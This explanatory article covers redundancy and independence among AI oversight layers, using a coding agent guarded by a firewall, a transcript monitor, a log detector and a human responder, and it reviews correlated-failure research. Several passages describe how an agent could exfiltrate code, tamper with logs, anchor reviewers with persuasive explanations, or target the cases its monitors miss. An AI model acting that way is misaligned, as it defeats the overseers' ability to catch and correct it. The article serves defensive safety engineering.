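# Keeping redundant AI oversight layers independent: physical separation and active mitigation

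## What independence means for layers of AI oversight

AI oversight means monitoring an AI system and restraining or stopping it when it does something harmful. It matters most for AI agents, which act through software tools (running code, editing files, calling other services) with little step-by-step supervision. A company that runs such an agent usually uses more than one safeguard. It may block the agent's access to the internet, have another AI model check its actions, and keep a person on call who can shut it down. Engineers call this defence in depth, and nuclear power and aviation relied on it long before AI developers did.

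The argument for layering AI oversight is that no single safeguard is good enough. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) doubt that any one technique can provide the very high level of safety that catastrophic risks call for. They note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI now both appeal to defence in depth when describing their safety work. This is fairly recent. In December 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical software, reported in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that none of the corporate or national AI safety frameworks they had examined mentioned defence in depth.

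The *primary system* is the AI system whose failure the oversight is meant to catch or contain. "Failure" includes both ordinary bugs and an agent pursuing something its operators never asked for. An *oversight layer* is any means of restraining, watching or stopping the primary system, whether hardware, software, another model or a person. *Redundancy* means having more than one layer able to prevent the same harm. *Independence* means that the failure of the primary system, or of one layer, does not make another layer more likely to fail.

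People easily confuse redundancy with independence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary defines redundancy as alternative equipment, any one piece of which can do the job whatever the state of the others, which already assumes a good deal of independence. Here, redundancy has a narrower meaning, the number of oversight layers. A company can add redundancy by installing another monitor, but it has to design the layers to be independent and then check that they are.

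### A coding agent and its four layers

Suppose a company lets a coding agent work for hours at a time on its research cluster, a group of linked servers that also holds the company's unreleased code. One harm the company worries about is the agent copying that code to a server outside. There are four layers:

- a network block, which refuses connections from the cluster to the outside;
- a transcript monitor, a second AI model that reads the running record of the agent's reasoning and commands and raises an alarm if something looks wrong;
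- a detector that scans the network logs for unusual traffic;
- a human responder, who receives the alarms and can stop the run.

The four layers do not give four independent chances to prevent the theft, because the monitor and the detector can't stop anything without the responder. Either the block stops the theft, or an alarm alerts the responder and she stops it. Within that second route, the two alarms back each other up but nothing backs up the responder, so if she is asleep, the code can still be stolen even when both alarms work perfectly.

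The IAEA sets two conditions for calling equipment independent, and both apply here. The equipment must be able to do its job whether or not other equipment is working, and it must not be impaired by the effects of the event it exists to handle. Under the first condition, the log detector has to keep running when the transcript monitor crashes. Under the second, which is easier to overlook, an agent that starts deleting files must not be able to delete the logs, because the detector would then fail in exactly the situation the company bought it for. *Independence and Non-interference* (2009), a paper on car electronics, likewise holds that independence matters particularly between a function and the safety mechanism that guards it.

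### Why a second layer may add little

Two monitors that each miss 5% of failures will each miss 500 in a test of 10,000 failures. If their misses are independent, the second monitor catches 95% of the 500 that the first missed, leaving 25, or 0.25% of the total. If they always miss the same cases, all 500 remain and the second monitor adds nothing. Each monitor scores 95% on its own in both situations, so testing them separately cannot show whether their misses are independent.

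The gap between independent and correlated failure rates widens as layers are added. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is ten times worse than a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes current practice reasonably well when it says that everyone recommends layers without saying how much a layer helps.

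Real layers fall somewhere between these extremes, and Yang (2026) provides some measurements in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. The paper collected verdicts on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a safeguard should have blocked. The verdicts came from AI judges, chat models that read an action and decide whether to allow it, and from a fixed set of 174 text-matching rules. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the bad actions. If their errors had been independent, they would together have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%. The rules alone were weaker, missing 13.4%, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

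The same data show that a layer's solo score can be a misleading guide to what it adds to other layers. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. A crude blocklist that missed 86% of bad actions on its own still caught a few that panels of this kind had allowed, at least when a referral to a human counts as a miss.

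These figures deserve some caution because they come from Yang's single-author preprint, and nobody in the experiment was trying to get past the safeguards. In a domain the rules did not target, they missed about half of the bad actions, and pairing them with a judge gave a result only midway between full overlap and independence. An agent that chooses its actions with the safeguards in mind could worsen these results more than any change of domain, so independence on a fixed set of test cases is a much weaker property than independence against an agent that picks the cases.

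The pattern is older than AI, though. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared twenty-seven versions of a program that programmers had written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Nogueira and colleagues found much the same in AI-written code. They ran twelve models on 224 problems, and programs from different models kept failing on the same tests. A majority vote of five achieved less than half the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed.

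Reviewers' misses coincide partly because some cases are hard. Even two reviewers that share no parts will both tend to miss a subtle flaw and catch a blatant one. Yang estimated that difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the measure. Not every joint miss is therefore proof of a shared defect, and removing every shared part may still leave the rate of joint misses above the product of the separate rates.

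### Common causes and cascades

Engineers call failures *dependent* when the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities. This definition comes from the car industry's safety standard, as quoted in exida's *iso 26262 independence and related terms*. Dependent failures come in two kinds, which need different remedies.

In a *common-cause failure*, several layers fail because of one shared cause. For example, the transcript monitor and the log detector might both need the same login service to read their data. If that service goes down, both lose access to their data, although neither layer's failure caused the other's.

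In a *cascading failure*, one component's failure causes another to fail. Suppose the transcript monitor develops a fault and sends the responder four hundred false alarms in an hour. She stops opening alarms and misses a real one from the log detector. A limit on how many alarms the monitor may send would have kept its fault from affecting the second layer. Such a limit would not have helped with the login service, but a second login service would have.

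Industries differ on whether a cascading failure can count as a common-cause failure. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines the two separately, while the IAEA includes an unintended cascade among the possible causes of a common-cause failure. The road-vehicle usage is more helpful for AI because the primary system can itself start a cascade. For example, an agent that fills the disk on which the detector stores its logs has disabled an oversight layer, whether or not it was trying to.

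ISO also uses the term common mode failure for several parts failing in the same manner, and gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors. If they disagree by 5 °C or more, the system assumes a fault and goes to a safe state, but if both drift the same way, it doesn't detect the fault. Comparing the verdicts of two AI monitors has the same weakness. The more likely the monitors are to make the same mistakes, the weaker the evidence their agreement provides that they are right.

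### What diversity removes and what separation removes

A designer who knows that two layers share a cause of failure can remove it in two broad ways, which are not substitutes for each other. *Physical separation* means keeping the layers apart by distance, barriers, or separate hardware and wiring. *Diversity* means building them on different designs, data or principles so that they do not share faults.

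If two identical monitors run in separate buildings, a fire in one building leaves the other monitor running. But because both use the same model and instructions, they share the same design faults, and a harmful command that one misses will very probably get past the other too. Two quite different monitors on one server have different weak spots, but a single power failure would shut down both.

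| Shared cause | Identical monitors, separate buildings | Different monitors, one server |
|---|---|---|
| Fire or power failure at one site | One keeps working | Both stop |
| Design fault in a monitor | Both have it | The other may still catch the case |
| One administrator account that can switch off both | Both exposed | Both exposed |
| A case too hard for either monitor | Both likely to miss it | Both likely to miss it |

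The lower half of the table is harder to address, because a company can pay for separate buildings and a second supplier and still leave one password that disables every oversight layer.

Diversity is also a matter of degree, and changing vendors may add little. The IAEA lists different manufacturers and different working principles as separate forms of diversity. In Yang's experiment, every pair of the four judges, including pairs from different vendors, missed the same cases more often than chance would explain. A judge paired with text-matching rules, which work on a different principle and use no model output, came close to independence. On that evidence, the log detector is probably a better partner for the transcript monitor than a second transcript monitor from another company. It works on different data, and nothing the agent writes in its transcript can make a large outgoing transfer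 look smaller in the network logs.

### Separation, isolation and mitigation

Like physical separation, *logical isolation* keeps layers apart, but through software on shared hardware. A sandbox, for example, confines a program to a restricted set of files and operations. A virtual machine makes one computer behave like several, each with its own operating system.

Most of what AI developers call isolation is logical, meaning that software enforces it. The agent and the monitor may appear to have separate computers while sharing the same processors and relying on the same software to keep them apart. A single flaw in that software can make both fail. Sandboxes are still useful because they take few resources and prevent many problems, but the separation they provide depends on the software being correct, which is hard to establish. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*,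 Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) count the mechanisms that maintain a system's internal boundaries among the hardest engineering problems in computer science, and they advise against home-made solutions.

Distance alone does not make oversight layers independent. If a server in one city can log in to a server in another, a failure can still spread between them. Nuclear engineers encountered this problem with wiring, so the engineering society IEEE's (2018) criteria for safety circuits in nuclear plants combine physical separation with electrical isolation.

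The network block in the example is physical if the cluster has no cable or radio link to the outside. If the block is instead a rule in the operating system of the server the agent runs on, it is logical and holds only as long as the agent cannot change the rule.

*Active mitigation* means detecting a failure under way and acting to suppress, interrupt or limit it. The standard industrial example is a reactor's protection system, which the IAEA defines as a system that monitors the reactor and starts protective action when it senses an abnormal condition. The transcript monitor, the log detector and the responder together form the same kind of system.

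Unlike a barrier, mitigation depends on detecting that the agent has gone wrong. The network block stops every outside connection, harmless or not, so it doesn't need that judgement. For mitigation to work, the monitor has to flag the right step, the alarm has to reach the responder, she has to believe it, and the stop command has to work, all before the harm is complete. That time limit is hard to meet with AI agents. Yang points out that an agent with tool access can delete a production database in a single call, so a responder who arrives two minutes later can only prevent further deletions.

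The block works without an alarm, but it is not quite passive. The IAEA reserves *passive component* for things that work without power, movement or an outside signal, such as a pipe or a vessel. A firewall needs power and a correct configuration, and someone can switch it off.

Barriers, however, cover only the routes their designers thought of. The network block won't stop the agent from corrupting research data inside the cluster, but the transcript monitor might catch that, even if nobody had listed it as a danger. Barriers can also give people more time to respond. Nuclear designers use the term "grace period" for the time a plant stays safe without staff action, and the IAEA gives typical values from 20 minutes to 12 hours. If a coding agent has broad permissions and no barriers, people may have only seconds to respond.

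Every mitigation can itself fail. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay and must then consider the hazards of that system failing. Similarly, a stop button for a coding agent may not work when it is needed, or it may trigger by mistake and discard hours of good work. After a few false triggers, someone will be tempted to disconnect it.

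## Finding what the layers share

Layers often share causes of failure unintentionally, so a company has to look for these deliberately. Carmakers do this with a *dependent failure analysis* (DFA). *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from the open-source car-software project Eclipse S-CORE, lists such causes. Two components may use the same operating system or library, read the same input, or have been built by the same people. One may also send the other faulty messages or use up its memory or processor time.

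A similar analysis for AI oversight has five steps:

1. List the oversight layers that guard against one particular harm.
2. List everything each layer needs in order to work.
3. Mark every item that a layer shares with another layer or with the primary system.
4. Mark every path by which the primary system can influence a layer.
5. Repeat the analysis after each change.

The first step is to specify a single harm, because a layer that guards against one harm may do nothing about another. The network block, for example, does not prevent research data from being corrupted.

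The second step takes the most work, because each thing a layer depends on has dependencies of its own. The transcript monitor needs a login service, the login service needs a server, and the server needs power. The search can reasonably stop at something the company doesn't control, such as the public electricity supply. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection systems of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, suggests comparing two safeguards by what they measure, the technology they use, the path their signals take, how they act, and their source of power. The transcript monitor and the log detector measure different things, but if both send their alarms through one messaging service, they share a signal path.

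Diagrams and dashboards are a poor basis for the dependency list. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes one operator's experience with a software platform that AI agents wrote. Checks worked well for behaviour the operator could observe directly. The clearest failures were in backups, audits, the completeness of monitoring and automatic recovery, which the operator could judge only from software-generated evidence. This is a single case, but a dependency list contains many items of this kind. A more reliable method is to switch an item off during a test and see which layers stop working.

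The third step can produce a very long list. Eclipse S-CORE shortens it by counting a library as shared only if both a function and its safety mechanism use it. But the checklist rates every entry as "medium" importance, so a team has to do its own ranking. The team can start by asking whether an item's failure would disable the layers while leaving the primary system running. If the failure would also stop the primary system, the shared item is much less of a concern.

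The checklist's entries on interference, such as blocked programs and exhausted memory, are a useful start for the fourth step, but they describe accidents, and an agent might cause the same problems on purpose. Unlike a faulty brake controller, an agent can also write text that persuades an overseer that nothing is wrong.

### The table for the coding agent

Suppose the company has put its network block on a firewall, a device through which all traffic leaving the cluster should pass. The table lists what each of the four layers relies on to help prevent code theft. Italics mark anything a layer shares with another layer or with the agent. The base model is the general-purpose model that a developer adapts to make a more specialised one.

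| Need | Network block | Transcript monitor | Log detector | Responder | Can the agent affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | *Cluster supply* | *Cluster supply* | *Cluster supply* | Laptop and phone batteries | No |
| Host | *Firewall* | *Server 7* | *Server 7* | Laptop | Yes, if its jobs can run on server 7 |
| Network | None beyond the firewall | *Cluster network* | *Cluster network* | *Cluster network*, for the stop command | Yes, by overloading it |
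| Credentials | Network administrator's account | *Company login* | *Company login* | *Company login* | Yes, if it finds a password |
| Log source | None | Transcript store | Traffic log from the *firewall* | Alarms from monitor and detector | Yes, if it can edit the transcript store |
| Base model and training data | None | *Same base model as the agent* | Thresholds based on past traffic | None | Yes, because past traffic includes its own |
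| Text the agent writes | None | *The whole transcript* | None | *The agent's explanation, copied into the alarm* | Yes, directly |
| Staff | *Platform team* | Safety team | *Platform team* | *Platform team* | Yes, through what they read |
| Settings | *Settings repository* | *Settings repository* | *Settings repository* | On-call instructions in the *settings repository* | Yes, if it can change files there |

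The firewall appears in two rows because it hosts the network block and writes the traffic log that the detector reads. If the firewall crashes in a way that lets traffic through, or if someone plugs in a cable that bypasses it, the code can leave the cluster without being logged. The detector then raises no alarm, and the only protection left is the transcript monitor with the responder behind it. This shared dependence on the firewall is easy to miss because the block and the detector would each pass a separate test, and on a diagram the detector looks like a backup for the block.

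A search along each row would have missed the shared item, because it is a host for one layer and a log source for the other. The remedy is to record the traffic on a second device, such as a router further out. An alarm that sounds when the log stops would be cheaper, but it would detect only the crash. With the cable, the firewall would keep logging the rest of the traffic, so the alarm would not sound.

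A dependency of this kind made an outage at Roblox, the online gaming company, much harder to diagnose. Roblox (2022) reported that its critical monitoring systems relied on Consul, the software that failed in the outage of 28 to 31 October 2021. Consul helps services find one another on a network. When it failed, engineers lost monitoring that would have given them a better view of the cause. Roblox afterwards worked on removing circular dependencies from its monitoring.

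Of the other shared items, the cluster's power supply is less serious than the company login. The power supply appears in three columns, but the agent needs it too, so a complete power cut stops the theft along with the safeguards, unless the agent's servers have backup power and server 7 does not. The two alarms and the responder's stop command all depend on the company login. If it fails, only the network block remains, and the agent may carry on working.

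The layers also share staff. The platform team maintains the firewall, runs the detector and answers the alarms. If one of its engineers wrongly believes that a destination is safe, she may open the firewall to it and then dismiss the alarm about it. A responder from another team would be less likely to repeat the mistake, but might know less about the network.

### How the agent can influence its overseers

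Some of the entries in the last column are ordinary security problems. Agents shouldn't be able to edit the transcript store or run jobs on the monitor's server, and a company can withdraw those permissions. Text the agent writes is harder to deal with, because the transcript monitor has to read it to do its job.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined this problem in the setting of the running example, a coding agent at work inside an AI laboratory. One of the four authors is at Oxford, one is at the AI-risk organisation SaferAI, and two are independent. They modelled a generic laboratory from what developers and regulators have published, and applied three methods from other safety-critical industries:

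- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a written plan for missing responsibilities and missing feedback.
- Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) asks how a control action could cause harm, for example because someone gives a stop command too late or not at all.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for harm that arises when ordinary variations in several tasks combine, even though no part has failed.

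The FRAM analysis produced a pattern that the paper calls rationale-anchored review. A coding agent writes a code change and an explanation of it. The developer submits both together, and the reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code. She then tends to check that the code does what the agent says, rather than judging independently whether the change is a good idea. Carlucci and colleagues stress that haste is not the cause, since a careful reviewer can be anchored too.

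Another layer might correct the reviewer, but often too late. According to Carlucci and colleagues, both Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring agent sessions after they finish, so the monitor's risk score may arrive after the laboratory has merged the change. The reviewer then decides mainly from the code, the agent's explanation and the endorsement of the developer, who may have relied on the same explanation.

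*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cites earlier research in which people often failed to spot mistakes in AI output and relied on it too much. Agents are harder to oversee because people have to assess a series of actions as well as a result, and a developer may be overseeing agents on several projects under time pressure.

In the running example, the alarm that reaches the responder includes the agent's explanation. She might read "large transfer from the code store" with a note that the agent was backing up its work, and go back to bed. The company could show her only the facts until she has written down what she thinks happened, and then show her the explanation. This would probably reduce anchoring, although Carlucci and colleagues did not test it. She would still need the explanation eventually to tell a backup from a theft.

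The agent can also influence its overseers slowly, through its ordinary work. Carlucci and colleagues call this codebase saturation. The agent writes code, tests and documentation, the laboratory merges them, and the agent reads them as background for its next task. Reviewers also use this material to judge what is normal. If the agent has a consistent blind spot, the tests that should catch its mistakes may share it after some months. The log detector in the table has a similar weakness because its thresholds come from past traffic. If the agent has been making large transfers for harmless reasons, a harmful one of the same size will look ordinary.

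Carlucci and colleagues respond by requiring developers to establish and maintain evaluation criteria, monitoring tools and training data independently of the system under evaluation. If the system has influenced any of these, the developer should quarantine them until it can rebuild them from independent sources. Meeting this requirement could take a lot of work in a laboratory where agents write much of the code. A more modest version would be to keep a small set of tests and a sample of traffic that no agent has touched.

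This part of the analysis should also cover the responder's stop command. One failure scenario in the paper is a shutdown that works only if the program cooperates, so an unresponsive program can delay it indefinitely. The stop command should therefore need nothing from the agent, and whoever fills in the table should check that this is the case.

### Shared models and shared training

An engineer can complete the power row by tracing cables. The base-model row is harder because nobody can examine a model and list everything its training has caused it to miss. The company can still record which layers use models from the same family and how the developers trained each model.

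*Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes the risk of using models from the same family. If one model writes software, a second defends it and a third tests it, all three may share blind spots. The first could then introduce a flaw that the second overlooks and the third never tests for. Using different families helps, but their errors are still somewhat correlated.

The training methods themselves can be a shared cause. Dung and Mai investigated this in their October 2025 preprint, which compares seven techniques for making AI systems safe through training or design. By a failure mode they mean any circumstance that gives a technique an appreciable chance of not keeping a system safe, and they consider seven:

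- developers are unwilling or unable to pay what safety costs in money or performance;
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- systems learn early in their development to pretend that they share human goals;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, produces bad behaviour in general;
- checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
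- the behaviour that a system learns in safety training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

Some judgements in Dung and Mai's summary table differ from the detailed discussion that follows it, so the counts below give both versions.

| Technique | What it does | Failure modes in their table | Failure modes in their discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours what they rate highly | 5 | 5 |
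| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI model gives the ratings, following written principles | 6 | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 | 2 |
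| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear | 2, and 1 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and training passes on the combined skill | 2 | 4 |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current systems, but they share five failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to a common approach, since all three take a model that has learned from a huge body of data, then fine-tune it and adjust it with feedback. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these techniques carries high risk, and argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it is less reliable on its own.

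The disagreements do not affect those three rows. For iterated amplification, the table rules out deception and collusion as failure modes, but the discussion says the technique may be prone to both. For Scientist AI, the table marks capability advances as unclear, but the discussion counts them as a failure mode. The same discrepancies appear in the version published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference.

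Differences between the paper's table and its discussion weaken one of its recommendations. Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because they have the fewest failure modes. But iterated amplification has as many failure modes as representation engineering in the table, and twice as many in the discussion. The paper's proposal to combine debate with representation engineering is better supported. These two share only one failure mode in the table, the dangerous carry-over from safety training. A later passage wrongly exempts representation engineering from that one too.

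All of these entries are theoretical judgements rather than test results, and the paper describes them as exploratory and uncertain. The counts also give equal weight to very different problems. A high cost makes developers less likely to use a technique, whereas collusion can defeat one already in use. Two techniques that share a failure mode may still rarely fail together.

The study also excludes runtime monitoring, so its seven techniques include none of the coding agent's four layers. Dung and Mai regard monitoring as a promising addition because it is so different from those techniques. This is true of the firewall but less so of the transcript monitor, which is a trained model. If the monitor's developer used the same kind of feedback training as the agent's developer, a condition that defeats the training could make both the agent misbehave and the monitor unreliable. The company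 should therefore record the monitor's training method in the base-model row, along with its model family.

### How independence erodes

A dependency table describes the layers only as they were when someone completed it. Some later changes are obvious, such as a new server, supplier or version of the agent. Eclipse S-CORE asks engineers to recheck their earlier results when they analyse a new feature, and an AI company could recheck its table before each such change goes live.

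A new agent model is probably the change that most calls for retesting the layers. Carlucci and colleagues use the term "model swap discontinuity" for cases where the agent's behaviour changes overnight while its monitor remains tuned to the previous model. They note that this could happen when a laboratory releases a model to its own staff before finishing the usual tests or building suitable monitors. Upgrading the monitor to the same new model may only replace this problem with another, since the agent and the monitor would then share a base model. A company would do better to test its existing monitor on transcripts from the new agent first, and to limit the agent's permissions until the results are in.

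Small changes are easier to miss. Carlucci and colleagues describe a pattern of correlated control drift, in which each adjustment is reasonable by itself. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the number of changes to review grows. Productivity pressure, alarm fatigue, and growing trust in the agent drive all of these decisions, so the safeguards tend to weaken together.

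One exception in the running example shows this. A researcher needs the agent to send files to an outside storage service, so the platform team opens the firewall to that address. The transfers set off the log detector, so the team raises the detector's threshold for the address. The safety team sets the transcript monitor to treat the address as approved. After a dozen harmless alarms, the responder stops looking closely at anything that mentions the address. All four layers now have a gap at that address, although they share no more hardware than before.

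The settings row gives some warning of this, because all four layers depend on the same repository. Similarly, in the laboratory that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, the function that sets policies and permissions shapes the work of the developer, the agent, the reviewer and the monitor. Their STECA analysis found that published safety frameworks describe mechanisms such as sandboxes and access controls but don't specify who updates the underlying rules. The code review that might catch a bad rule covers each change separately, not their combined effect. The published record also identifies a role that can expand a model's use before an audit is complete, but no role that can reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories may well have people who do these jobs without saying so publicly.

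Carlucci and colleagues' account of drift is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it with data from a laboratory. They relied on public descriptions of how staff are supposed to work, and they decline to rank the patterns by likelihood or severity. They say other analysts could reasonably have drawn the system differently. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so the analysis does not cover an agent that adapts its behaviour to get around its controls.

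The company also needs to repeat the analysis on fixed dates, because no single exception looks important enough to trigger a new one. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measurements that could reveal drift between those dates: the number and age of exceptions, the share of agent activity under monitoring, the time from alarm to intervention, the volume of agent-written changes relative to the number of reviewers, and the quality of a sample of reviews. An expiry date on each exception would also help, because someone would have to justify keeping it. When the storage exception comes up for renewal, that person should check all four layers, because closing the firewall again would leave the raised threshold, the monitor's instructions and the responder's habits unchanged.

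## Estimating how often the layers fail together

A dependency table shows which layers could fail together, but not how often they will. To estimate that, a company needs each layer's *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the layer does not work when it is needed. For a monitor, this is the miss rate, the share of harmful actions it lets through. The company also needs to know how correlated the layers' failures are, which is much harder to find out.

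If any one alarm stops the agent, a harmful action gets through only when every monitor misses it, so the number to estimate is the joint miss rate.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers often use the *beta-factor model*, which divides a layer's failures into two parts. A fraction, β, comes from shared causes that strike all the layers at once, and the remaining failures are independent. If n layers each fail with probability p, they all fail together with a probability of roughly

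βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose that each monitor misses 5% of harmful actions and β is 10%. Shared causes then account for a tenth of those misses, or 0.5% of harmful actions. Each monitor misses the other 4.5% for independent reasons, so two monitors both miss for independent reasons about 0.2% of the time. Their joint miss rate is 0.70%, nearly three times the 0.25% that full independence would give. A third monitor reduces it to 0.51%. Adding more monitors cannot bring it below 0.5%, because the shared causes disable the new ones as well.

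Reducing β can lower the joint miss rate more than adding monitors can. If the company cuts β to 5% by removing shared parts, two monitors have a joint miss rate of 0.48%, which is lower than a hundred monitors could reach with β at 10%.

Choosing β is the hard part. For industrial equipment, engineers can use the scoring method in Part 6 of the international safety standard IEC 61508. They award points for measures such as separating the channels, using different technologies and training staff, then use a table to convert the total into a β. For a pair of channels, β is between 0.5% and 10%. The method covers hardware failures, so it offers little help with two AI monitors that may have learned the same mistakes from the same data.

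β can be far higher for AI monitors. The overlap that Yang measured between two AI judges corresponds to a β of about 47%, while the same calculation for a judge paired with text-matching rules gives a β close to zero. A figure of 10% borrowed from industrial practice would have been far too low for the first pair and far too high for the second.

A single β also describes some groups of layers poorly, because the model cannot represent a cause that disables two layers out of three. In the running example, a firewall crash can disable the network block and the log detector but leave the transcript monitor working.

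### Why hard cases produce joint misses

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) derives how much hard cases add to the joint miss rate. The NASA report covers programs that different programmers write to one specification, but the mathematics applies equally well to monitors.

They give each case x a difficulty, θ(x), which is the proportion of all the monitors a developer might have built that would miss it. The result then takes four steps:

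1. A monitor picked at random misses case x with probability θ(x). Averaged over the cases that arise in use, its miss rate is p = E[θ], where E means the average.
2. A second monitor, picked independently, also misses case x with probability θ(x). Both miss it with probability θ(x)².
3. Averaged over all cases, the joint miss rate is E[θ²].
4. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between cases, is E[θ²] − p². The joint miss rate is therefore p² + Var(θ).

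A variance is never negative, so under these assumptions the joint miss rate cannot be lower than p². The two are equal only if every case is equally difficult. Otherwise, a miss by one monitor is a sign that the case is hard, so the other is more likely to miss it too.

For example, suppose 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard, and each monitor misses 1% of the easy cases and 41% of the hard ones. Each monitor's average miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41%, or 5%. Two monitors both miss 0.01% of the easy cases and 16.81% of the hard ones. Their joint miss rate is 1.69%, instead of the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent across all cases. The excess of 1.44 percentage points is the variance of the miss rate across cases, and nearly all the joint misses are hard cases.

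The table shows the joint miss rate as the company adds monitors that each miss 5%.

| Monitors | Independent | β = 10% | β = 31.5% | Easy and hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% | 1.69% | 1.69% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 1.58% | 0.69% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% | 1.58% | 0.28% |

The last two columns agree for one and two monitors, then differ. If the joint misses come from a shared cause, such as a login service that both monitors use, a third monitor that also uses it will catch almost none of what the first two miss. If they come from hard cases, a third monitor still catches more than half of what the first two miss. The company cannot determine which situation it is in by testing only single monitors and pairs.

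These figures also depend on how often each kind of case arises. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that cases arrive at random with fixed frequencies, which is reasonable for a program that processes sensor readings. But an agent trying to avoid its monitors would favour the hard cases. If it attempted only those, each monitor would miss 41% of its actions, and two monitors would both miss the same action 16.8% of the time, ten times the figure from random testing.

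Requiring a majority of monitors to agree before the alarm sounds catches fewer cases than letting any one monitor sound it. Eckhardt and Lee analysed majority votes, and their formula gives three such monitors a miss rate of 3.7% in the example, only slightly better than the 5% of a single monitor. On any case that more than half of all possible monitors would miss, adding voters makes a correct verdict less likely. A majority vote does reduce false alarms, so a company with an exhausted responder might still want one, but it gives up most of the protection the extra monitors could provide.

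### Programs written by separate teams

A year after Eckhardt and Lee's report, Knight and Leveson published an experiment in which programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program. In one million tests, the versions were extremely reliable individually, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson concluded that any reliability estimate for a multi-version system has to include dependent errors.

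Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, read the experiment's results as evidence that the average benefit of a second version can be considerable. They add that Airbus flight control systems have flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure where the designers used diverse software. But there is no way to work out the benefit for one particular pair. Two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands will usually do better together than either alone, but nobody can assume that they will fail together only once in a million.

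The outlook improves if the two layers find different cases hard. Littlewood and Rushby give the formula for this situation, which comes from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller:

joint failure rate = p(A) × p(B) + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for layer A tend to be hard for layer B too, and negative when they tend to be easy for B. A negative covariance puts the joint failure rate below the product of the two layers' individual failure rates. Suppose the transcript monitor has the easy and hard cases described above, while the log detector misses 1% of the monitor's hard cases and about 5.4% of its easy ones. The detector, like the monitor, misses 5% of cases overall, but both layers miss only 0.09% of cases together. For example, a large transfer with a very convincing explanation would be hard for the monitor but easy for the detector.

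### Correlated errors in language models

Transcript monitors are language models, and researchers have measured how often such models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on Hugging Face. If wrong answers were random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time, respectively.

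These percentages measure how often the models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, so they are not values of β. A company needs to know how often both fail in the first place. When monitors can only allow or block an action, any two that miss a theft will have given the same wrong answer. Still, the results suggest that models tend to go wrong for similar reasons.

Kim and colleagues' results also show which pairs of models to avoid. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.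 Anyone who used suppliers' names to fill in the base-model row of a dependency table would have listed the two as separate.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend using a different measure. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions because both are usually right, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike good models are. The paper's measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, so it is 0 for independent models and rises as models' mistakes overlap more. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even in comparisons limited to models from different developers. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

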